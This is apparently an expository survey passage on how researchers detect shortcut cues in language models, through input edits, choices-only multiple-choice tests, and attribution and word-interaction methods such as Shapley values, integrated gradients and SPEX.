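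A test on film reviews suggests that editing alone doesn't always reduce a model's confidence. *UNMASK* removed words such as "terrible" from reviews while keeping the sentiment, and BERT's probabilities fell by less than one point on average. The paper concludes that the model wasn't exploiting these words. But the edited reviews still had to express the same opinion in other words, so the result only shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words. None of the ten IMDB patterns involved the ratings that Friedman and colleagues found in the same dataset.

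Nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns involve both sentences, but this doesn't prove that BERT combines them. The pattern in the fourth row, for example, requires a common word such as "is" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Deleting "no" removes the pattern, but it could change the prediction even if BERT doesn't use the premise. Testing whether BERT uses the premise would require editing only that half of the pattern. The overlap patterns are different because overlap is a relation between the two sentences.

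*UNMASK* also tested models that detect toxic comments. The patterns were mostly lists of words, such as names of religions or ethnic groups, and a comment matched if it contained any word on the list. Removing the matching words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points in BERT, and RoBERTa did no better. More pretraining seems to have helped with lexical overlap but not with these simpler cues.

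### Answering without the question

The most thorough tests of this kind on large language models use multiple-choice questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, the answer choices from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always chooses the most common answer letter. Llama 2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

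They then tested whether the models could identify the answer from individual choices or needed to see all four together. In one version, a model saw one choice at a time and judged each true or false. If it accepted k of the four choices, including the correct one, it scored 1/k, the expected score from guessing among those it accepted. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong choices and 1/4 if it accepted none.

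On ARC and MMLU, models scored higher when they were given all four choices together than when they were given one at a time. Balepur and colleagues infer that the models use relations between the choices, for example picking the only even number among odd ones. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one choice at a time, which suggests that cues within individual choices were enough. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of an ending may show which of them wrote it.

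The evidence for combinations on ARC and MMLU is weaker than it looks, because a model can do better when it sees all the choices even if it scores each one separately and only compares the scores. Suppose a model finds the four choices 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% likely to be true. If it sees them together, it can pick the most likely one. If it has to answer true or false for each, it accepts all four and is right about only one.

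A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with pairs of questions that have the same two choices but opposite answers. For example, the choices might be "the sun" and "the rain", with each being the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly half of them right.

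The researchers collected 820 questions from six existing commonsense datasets by searching for pairs in which the correct answer to each question closely matched a wrong answer to the other. When 12 language models saw both the questions and the choices, their ranking was almost the same as on the original datasets (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical).

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models don't owe their high ranks mainly to choices-only shortcuts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that shortcuts have no effect. If all the models gained a similar amount from shortcuts, removing them would lower every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Both choices in each pair are also correct answers to some question, so the pairs remove individual cues that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, as well as patterns across the original set of choices.

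Balepur and colleagues (2025) gave newer models, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the answer choices with and without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question, so cues in the choices can't explain most of their performance. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, three models that answered without reasoning first did about as well with the choices alone. They may have relied on the choices even when they saw the question, or the question may have been too hard to help. Reasoning before answering widened the gap between the scores with and without the question, which suggests these models could make some use of it.

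Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt included the question, and in 15 of 36 when it included only the answer choices. Of 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning sorted by strategy, some relied on one choice at a time, as when a model picked "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things. Others compared the choices, for example by noting that three were non-renewable resources. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. One model chose 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, a cue that also depends on comparing the choices.

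A model's written reasoning can suggest what rule it uses, but confirming the rule requires editing the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine over three kitchen objects, then answered wrongly when a gas stove replaced the engine. Both answers fit a rule of picking the odd one out, which depends on the combination of options because no object is odd by itself. But this is a single example, and the new option could have changed the answer for other reasons.

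The evidence is less direct for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *UNMASK* searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be among the worse ones (an odds ratio of 6.4). In another part, the strongest pattern combined two cues, a request for personal information in the prompt and a refusal in the answer, but refusing may simply be the right response there. *UNMASK* didn't run any reward model on edited answers, so these results describe the benchmark and don't show what reward models use.

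### How edits can mislead

An edit that removes one cue can add another. Before HANS, researchers tested whether models rely on lexical overlap by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. If a model then changes its answer, it may be reacting to the lower overlap or to the strange phrase. A useful control is to add the phrase to both the premise and the hypothesis, which keeps the overlap high but makes the text just as strange.

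Training on edited examples carries the same risk. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. In another run, they left out the template in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, but kept the one in which it doesn't. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". Training on most of the templates did improve accuracy on some different sentences. On short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, accuracy on misleading examples rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.

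A model may also fail on unnatural text for reasons unrelated to the suspected rule. The one-word inputs that Gardner and colleagues used are an extreme case, but HANS also contains odd sentences such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". These sentences are unlikely to explain BERT's results, since it also got 0% on pairs of plain sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

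Several rules can lead a model to the same correct answer. BERT was right about half the time on HANS examples like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't entail "The senators ran". It might have learned what "unless" means, or only that a clause right after such a word isn't entailed. Another HANS template distinguishes these explanations. "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" doesn't entail "The doctors resigned" either, but BERT got 0% of such examples right, so the narrower rule fits both results.

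## What is lost when a combination is explained by one score per word

Editing an input only tests a rule that someone already suspects. An attribution scores every word, so it can reveal words that nobody suspected. But an input of ten words has 1,024 subsets, each with its own value v(S), and ten scores can't capture all that information. They mainly leave out how the words work together, and attribution methods differ in how they convert these joint effects into scores for single words.

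### Six ways to score a word

The table defines the most common methods. N is the set of all n words, S is a set of s words that doesn't include word i, and f is the model's output as a function of the numbers x that represent the input. The baseline x′ stands for an input without information, such as all zeros.

| Method | Score of word i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | v(N) − v(N without i) | the drop in output when only word i is masked |
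| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | the effect of reducing xᵢ to zero if that rate stayed the same |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | the same, with the rate averaged along a straight line from the baseline to the input |
| LIME | the φᵢ that minimise Σ π(z) · (v(z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ)² | the weight of word i in a linear model fitted to masked copies z of the input |
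| Shapley value | Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)], over all S | the average gain from adding word i, over all orders in which one could add the words |

In LIME, zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if not. π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and LIME usually also penalizes complexity. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient methods produce a score for each number, and these scores must be combined into one for the word, for example by adding them.

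Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a gradient describes only how the output changes near the input. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between 0 and 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. It then multiplies that average, 1/2, by the distance of 2, which gives the correct total of 1.

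### Four rules for two words

Take two words that are both present in a text, and a baseline with both absent. The table shows four rules that a model might apply to them:

| Rule | v with neither, one, both | Shapley values | Occlusion | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both words needed) | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| OR (either word is enough) | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Sum (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
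| XOR (exactly one word) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −2 |

For AND, each word adds 0 to the output if it is inserted first and 1 if it is inserted second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. For OR, it adds 1 if inserted first and 0 if inserted second, so its value is also 1/2. For XOR, it adds 1 if inserted first and subtracts 1 if inserted second, so its value is 0, even though deleting either word would change the output from 0 to 1.

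Three different rules therefore have the same Shapley values, but someone who wants to remove a shortcut needs to know which rule applies. Under AND, deleting either word stops the effect, but under OR only deleting both does. Occlusion distinguishes these rules, but under OR it gives both words a score of zero, so someone who looks only for high scores would miss them.

With two words, a word's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the interaction, and its occlusion score is its effect alone plus the whole interaction. In the invented "not good" example from the first section, "good" adds 2 alone and the interaction is −3, so its Shapley value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and its occlusion score is 2 − 3 = −1. The two scores differ on whether "good" counts for or against a positive label, but both are right, because the Shapley value averages the occlusion score with the effect of "good" alone.

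Integrated gradients needs a formula that is also defined between 0 and 1. The simplest ones are x₁x₂ for AND, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR. They are *multilinear*, which means no variable is multiplied by itself. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α, so the gradient for the first word is α for AND, 1 − α for OR and 1 − 2α for XOR. Integrated gradients averages these along the line and gets 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree on multilinear formulas with any number of words, because both split a product of k variables into k equal parts. Gradient times input uses only the end of the line, where the gradients are 1, 0 and −1, so it agrees with occlusion on these formulas.

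Real networks aren't multilinear, so the agreement doesn't hold for them. The formula x₁x₂² also gives the AND rule when each word is either present or absent, but integrated gradients scores the words 1/3 and 2/3. The difference comes entirely from inputs in which the words are partly present, which don't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with the smaller of two numbers, for an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

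LIME's scores depend on the weights π. If all four combinations have equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME gives the Shapley values in the table. As the fully masked copy gets less weight, the scores move towards those from occlusion. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived weights that make LIME reproduce Shapley values for any number of words. They note that LIME's usual weights are heuristic and don't do this.

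Occlusion scores can be used to detect interactions with little extra computation. With two words, the sum of their scores minus the total change in output, v(N) − v(∅), is exactly the interaction. For "not good", this is −4.5 − (−1.5) = −3. With more words, the difference mixes interactions of all sizes, which may cancel out, but a large difference still shows that the effects don't add. Shapley values always sum to the total change, so they can't reveal interactions in this way.

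### Scores for a pair of code words

The code words of Feng and colleagues are a useful test because neither word in a pair predicts the label alone. Suppose a model has learned their table of nine pairs perfectly. Given A in the premise and B in the hypothesis, it predicts entailment. Let v be the probability it assigns to that label. One can remove a code word by replacing it with a random draw from the three that may appear in its place.

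If only B stays, one in three draws for the premise produces an entailment pair, so v is 1/3. The same is true if only A stays. If both words are random, three of the nine pairs are entailments, so v is again 1/3. If both words stay, v is 1.

Suppose a model gives an output a probability of 1 when code words A and B both appear, and 1/3 otherwise. Adding A first doesn't change the probability, and adding it after B raises the probability by 2/3, so A's Shapley value is 1/3. B also gets 1/3. The interaction is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the entire gain over the baseline. Two unrelated words that each raised the probability by 1/3 would get the same Shapley values. Occlusion gives each code word 2/3, so its scores add up to twice the actual gain.

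The result also depends on what replaces a missing word. Suppose C always replaces A and D always replaces B. The pair C and D also means entailment, while the mixed pairs A/D and C/B don't, so v is 1 with neither original word, 0 with one and 1 with both. Both Shapley values are then zero, although the model uses only these two words. If F replaces B instead, v is 1 with both original words and 0 otherwise, and each word scores 1/2.

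*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several such ways to switch features off, including a fixed baseline and an average over the data, and explains that they give different Shapley values for the same model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices behind attribution methods: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference, the set of altered inputs and the rule for passing scores back through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and recommend reporting these choices along with the scores.

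### Measuring what Shapley values leave out

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the features average zero, all three have a Shapley value of 1 in both models at the input (1, 1, 1). But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2.

They also describe an invented admissions rule that depends only on gender and department, each coded as +1 or −1. An applicant is admitted if the two have opposite signs. For one rejected applicant, v is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with only one known and 0 with both known, as in the XOR row above. Both features get a Shapley value of 0, so someone using this explanation to check the rule for discrimination would find none, even though this applicant would have been admitted with the other gender.

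They propose reporting a *residual* with each Shapley value. To calculate a feature's residual, one lists how much the feature adds to v in every possible context. If it always adds the same amount, the residual is zero. Otherwise, one finds the closest approximation to this list that a separate value function could produce, and the residual is the difference between the list and the approximation. The same calculation also gives the Shapley value.

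With two words, the length of each residual is half the size of the interaction: 1/2 for AND and OR, 0 for the sum, 1 for XOR and 1/3 for the code words. The length therefore separates the sum from the other rules and shows that the zeros in the XOR row leave out an interaction. It doesn't distinguish AND from OR, because their interactions differ only in sign and the length has no sign.

Kumar and colleagues tested residuals on a decision tree that predicts from the hour and the light level whether an office is occupied. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the values of v were:

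| Known | Predicted chance that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light | 0.40 |
| hour and light | 0.01 |

Light raises the prediction by 0.16 on its own but lowers it by 0.24 once the hour is known. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, −0.04, which looks negligible. The residual's length of 0.20 indicates that this small score combines two larger, opposite effects.

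A non-zero residual doesn't show which other feature is involved, but residuals for groups can help. If A and B both have non-zero residuals and the pair has a residual of zero, the two words interact only with each other. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since v must be calculated for every subset. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, which is enough for many NLI examples but not for a film review. They hadn't tested whether people make better decisions when they see residuals.

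### When scores are no better than guessing

A more general result concerns what anyone can infer from a score, even without interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- *Complete* methods produce scores that sum to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
- *Linear* methods, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, give each feature the score that it would get from its own function alone.

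Integrated gradients and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley-based methods, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores from methods with these properties are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing on questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls when a feature increases.

Complete attribution methods can give a feature the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. For example, two models each have one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output equals x everywhere. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from the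 input raises the first output and lowers the second. Linearity extends this example to models with many features.

The theorem applies only if the feature can take a range of values around the input and some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks can. "Guessing" here refers to the worst case. For any two behaviours and any way of deciding between them from the scores, the guaranteed chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

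The theorem limits what people can learn from attribution methods that satisfy both properties. Such methods exist, so it is inaccurate to summarise the theorem, as Sarpong and Commey do, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. They tested whether attributions could predict if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

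The theorem doesn't directly cover whether deleting a word would change the output, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. But the table of four rules shows that Shapley values fail on this question too. Deleting one word changes the output under AND but not under OR, yet the scores are the same for both rules. Replacing a word with one of many others, such as changing the 7 in a rating to another number, is closer to what the theorem covers. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

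Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs. For continuous features, this can take many runs. In one example with ten features, they estimate that detecting more than 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs. Words often require far fewer. Testing whether a prediction depends on one word takes two runs, and testing all combinations of two words takes four.

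### The case for additive scores

Defenders can reply that most of these failures come from using a score to measure something it wasn't defined to measure. A Shapley value is an average over contexts, so it needn't match the effect in any one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that mistakenly took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome.

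The definition isn't arbitrary either. Lundberg and Lee show that once v is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements together:

1. The scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output.
2. Features that are missing from the input get a score of zero.
3. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score doesn't fall.

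Under AND, neither word contributes more than the other, so it is reasonable to split the credit equally. The sizes of the scores are also meaningful because the scores add up. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives this as the reason to require completeness. For a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues added up the scores of all bonded pairs of atoms and attributed 46% of the prediction to them.

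The best argument for additive scores is that finding the words may be enough. If a model relies only on two code words, each gets 1/3 and all other words get zero. A person who sees this in a 30-word example can test one pair instead of all 435. Four runs of the model, with and without each word, will then reveal the rule, which the scores alone don't show. Sundararajan and colleagues used additive scores to find an unexpected cue in a question classifier, which treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

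Completeness also limits how badly this search can fail, because the scores can't all be zero if the prediction differs from the baseline output. The all-zero XOR result can occur only when the two are equal, as in the admissions example, where the applicant's score happened to equal the average. Choosing a baseline with a clearly different output avoids that case, but a single word can still get a score near zero if its effects cancel, as the effects of light did in the office example.

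In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) set a similar minimum standard: explanations should include the features the model relies on and leave out those it ignores. They point out that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that calling this property "importance" needs separate justification. When the goal is to find artifacts, that justification has to come from tests with a known answer. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions or the logic of the network, so even when it finds the right words, it doesn't show how the model combines them.

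### Attributions for generated text

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it has written becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for such a model has no clear meaning until someone specifies five things:

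- the score being explained, such as a probability
- what stays fixed
- which output it belongs to
- how the model generates text
- which features can receive credit

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

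Nguyen measured this with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own earlier words got 29% of it, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that format the conversation the rest. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for concluding from such numbers that the prompt mattered little. Restricting the credit to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and on average only 56% of the top five stayed the same.

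Holding the generated words fixed can hide a shortcut too. For example, a model might judge a film review in its prompt by writing "The reviewer gave it 3 out of 10, so the review is negative." When it writes "negative", the rating appears both in the review and in the model's own text. If either copy is enough (an OR rule), the rating in the review gets no credit while the generated copy is held fixed. Explaining the probability of the whole sentence avoids this, because the rating in the review then gets credit for making "3 out of 10" likely.

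Even for a single predicted token, the ranking of prompt tokens by importance depends on which score is attributed. Nguyen compared attributions of the predicted token's logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability and its log probability. The rank correlations between the resulting orders of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62, so the word ranked most important on one scale may be unimportant on the others.

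Completeness can also fail in practice, leaving scores that don't add up to the change in output. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can jump as integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input. Gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps along the line, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen kept the selection fixed. When he deleted words in the order given by the original scores, that ranking beat random orders on 91% of the tokens tested, so scores that don't add up can still help to locate influential words.

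Nguyen points out that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to integrated gradients on this model, because the method isn't complete there. But that is no reason to expect its scores to be more useful than those of a complete method for answering questions about the model's behaviour.

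## Measuring interactions between words directly

When an explanation gives one score per word, those scores include the words' joint effects. The alternative is to measure joint effects separately by giving each set of words its own score. The formulas for these scores are exact, but there are so many sets that practical methods leave some out, and they differ mainly in which ones.

### Two ways to split the output

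The *Möbius expansion* writes the output for any set S of kept words as a sum over the subsets of S:

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all subsets T of S

The term m(T) is included only if every word in T is present. For the empty set, it is the output with every word masked. For a single word, it is that word's effect alone, and for a pair, it is the pairwise interaction with all other words masked. The formula for m(T) is the alternating sum that Qin and colleagues use for groups of any size.

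In the *Fourier expansion*, every term counts for every input, and only its sign changes:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) F(T), summed over all sets T

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(S), summed over all sets S

The term for T is added if S contains an even number of the words in T and subtracted if S contains an odd number. F(∅) is the average output over all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input.

Here are both expansions for three of the two-word rules from the previous section:

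| Set | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | OR, Möbius | OR, Fourier | XOR, Möbius | XOR, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First word | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second word | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both words | 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

When both words are kept, the single-word terms change sign, so the AND rule gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 and the OR rule gives 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1. A negative single-word term therefore means that keeping the word raises the output on average.

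In the Fourier form, AND and OR have the same single-word terms, and the pair term is +1/4 for one and −1/4 for the other. This explains why their Shapley values are equal. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the conversion

Shapley value of word i = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of words

Fourier terms for pairs of words don't affect Shapley values, however long the input is, because terms for an even number of words cancel.

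The Möbius and Fourier expansions of the same rule can differ greatly in length. For ten words, an AND rule takes one Möbius term but 1,024 Fourier terms. A parity rule takes two Fourier terms, one of them the average, but 1,023 Möbius terms. An OR rule is long in both. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses a mix of AND terms and OR terms, which makes both AND rules and OR rules short.

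Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because it is less sensitive to noise. The Möbius term for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the term's error is typically about 5.7 times that of a single output. A Fourier term averages over all the outputs, so such errors mostly cancel.

### Averages and best fits

A Möbius term describes words against a blank background, which may not be the context one cares about. The *Shapley interaction index* (SII) averages over contexts instead:

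SII(S) = Σ Δ(S, T) / [(n − s + 1) · C(n − s, t)], summed over all sets T of words outside S

Here Δ(S, T) is the interaction of the s words in S when the t words in T are also present, and C(n − s, t) is the number of possible sets T of that size. For a pair, Δ is the four-term difference from the first section. The weights make every size of context count equally. The index also equals Σ m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over all sets T that contain S. (The appendix of *SPEX* prints m(S) in this sum, which must be a slip.)

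Other indices are the coefficients of a formula fitted to the model's outputs. Faith-Banzhaf fits a formula with a term for every set of words up to a chosen size, such as two, and counts all masks equally. Faith-Shap does the same but gives more weight to inputs in which nearly all or nearly none of the words are masked.

The rating "3 out of 10" shows how these differ. As before, treat "3", "out of" and "10" as three features, and suppose that the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise:

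| | SII | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 1/8 | 0 |
| Each feature | 1/3 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Each pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | – | 1 |

The SII values are separate averages and aren't meant to add up to the output. The Faith-Banzhaf coefficients are parts of one formula, so they all change when the maximum interaction size changes. With terms up to pairs, the formula predicts 7/8 for the complete rating and is off by 1/8 on each of the eight masks. It explains 86% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 43% for the best additive formula. The −1/4 for "3" only offsets the pair terms when some of the words are missing, and doesn't mean that the word lowers the output.

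### Groups of neighbours and groups built from pairs

Calculating interactions exactly for 20 words requires 2²⁰ masks, or 1,048,576 calls to the model. Considering only pairs requires far fewer calls for a sentence, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Considering only unbroken stretches of words reduces the number of candidates. A 20-word sentence has 210 of them, compared with about a million subsets. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) reports this restriction in the methods that extend *contextual decomposition*, an attribution method from 2018, to interactions, including one that builds hierarchical explanations. These methods could in principle handle "not good" or "3 out of 10", but not a code word in the premise that works together with one in the hypothesis. Some later hierarchical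 methods for long prompts score whole paragraphs first, then sentences and words. They need fewer model calls, but Kang and colleagues point out that they don't calculate interactions explicitly.

*Archipelago*, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require the words to be neighbours. As Jumelet and Zuidema describe it, it first measures how far each pair of features departs from additivity and uses these results to cluster the features into sets. It then scores each set as a whole:

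score of set I = output with only I present − output with nothing present

This score includes the words' separate effects as well as their interaction. In the invented "not good" example, the score is −1.5, but the interaction is −3. Each word also belongs to only one set, which is awkward if "not" modifies two adjectives. The number of calls still grows with the number of pairs, so the method suits sentences better than long documents.

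### SPEX: masks designed like a code

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids listing the candidates. It assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large and that each involves few words. It then chooses the masks so that the large terms can be worked out from the outputs:

1. Draw eight random groups of words, each with about half of the words in the text. Combine them in all 256 possible ways, keeping a word if it is in an odd number of the chosen groups, and run the model on each resulting mask.
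2. Apply the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, and every term of the full expansion is part of exactly one of them. If 100 large terms are spread at random over the sums, about two thirds of them share their sum with no other large term.
3. Choose a set of words and switch them in all 256 masks, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. A term changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its words. For example, the term for "never" and "fails" changes sign if one of these words is switched, but not if both are. Repeat this with other sets.
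4. Read the pattern of sign changes as a coded message that identifies the words in the term. The sets come from an error-correcting code (a BCH code), so the message survives some noise. The basic decoder works if the number of words in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.
5. Do all this with three different draws of the random groups. Whenever a term has been identified, subtract it from all three sums that contain it. This often leaves another term alone in its sum, and the process repeats until nothing new turns up.

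For 1,000 words, step 3 needs 55 sets in addition to the original masks, so the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls. The terms found this way form a *surrogate*, a simple formula that stands in for the model on this one input. Any of the indices above can be calculated from it.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and on 100 examples each from the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA with Llama 3.2 3B. DROP questions require reasoning about a paragraph, such as counting, and HotpotQA questions require several sentences from different articles. For generated answers, they based v on the original answer's probability after masking. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs over random masks that each surrogate explains. The additive column gives the better score of LIME and Banzhaf values (the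 single-word version of Faith-Banzhaf).

| Task | Number of features | SPEX | Best additive | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too expensive |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too expensive |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
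| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too expensive |

SPEX clearly beat the additive methods, but by less on the longest inputs. On short inputs it had little or no advantage over fitting all the small terms directly. With 16 to 31 HotpotQA sentences, Faith-Banzhaf up to triples reached an R² of 0.72, above SPEX. Shapley values did far worse than all of these, often with a negative R², but the comparison means little because they aren't designed to predict the outputs for random masks.

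A random mask removes about half of the words, so nearly all the test masks for a 1,000-word review keep between 450 and 550 words. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on reviews with about half their words missing. The surrogate could still be wrong about small edits to the original review, which are usually what someone checking for a shortcut wants to know about.

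HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf with interactions of up to three sentences. In one 128-sentence example, its top three-way interaction consisted of the three labelled sentences. This agreement with human labels suggests that the interactions are plausible, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

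A better example for finding shortcuts is an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so pulling the lever is pointless and may strain the reader. GPT-4o mini had to judge whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the usual version too well.

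Llama 3.2 3B answered the same problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This increase supports the explanation more directly than a high R² does, because they ran the model on an edited prompt that someone might actually write.

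### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees find the terms

Tens of thousands of calls per input are too many for most large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that large interactions usually come with large terms for some of their parts. For example, if "not", "very" and "good" have a large three-way term, then "not" and "good" probably have a large pair term too.

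The method has three main steps:

1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree asks about one word at a time, such as "is 'good' present?" and then "is 'not' present?"
3. Calculate the Fourier terms of the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for film reviews and image captions. A final regression can adjust their sizes.

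A tree can only produce terms for words that it splits on along the same path, and it selects each split to improve its predictions. It can easily find a pair if one of the two words is informative by itself.

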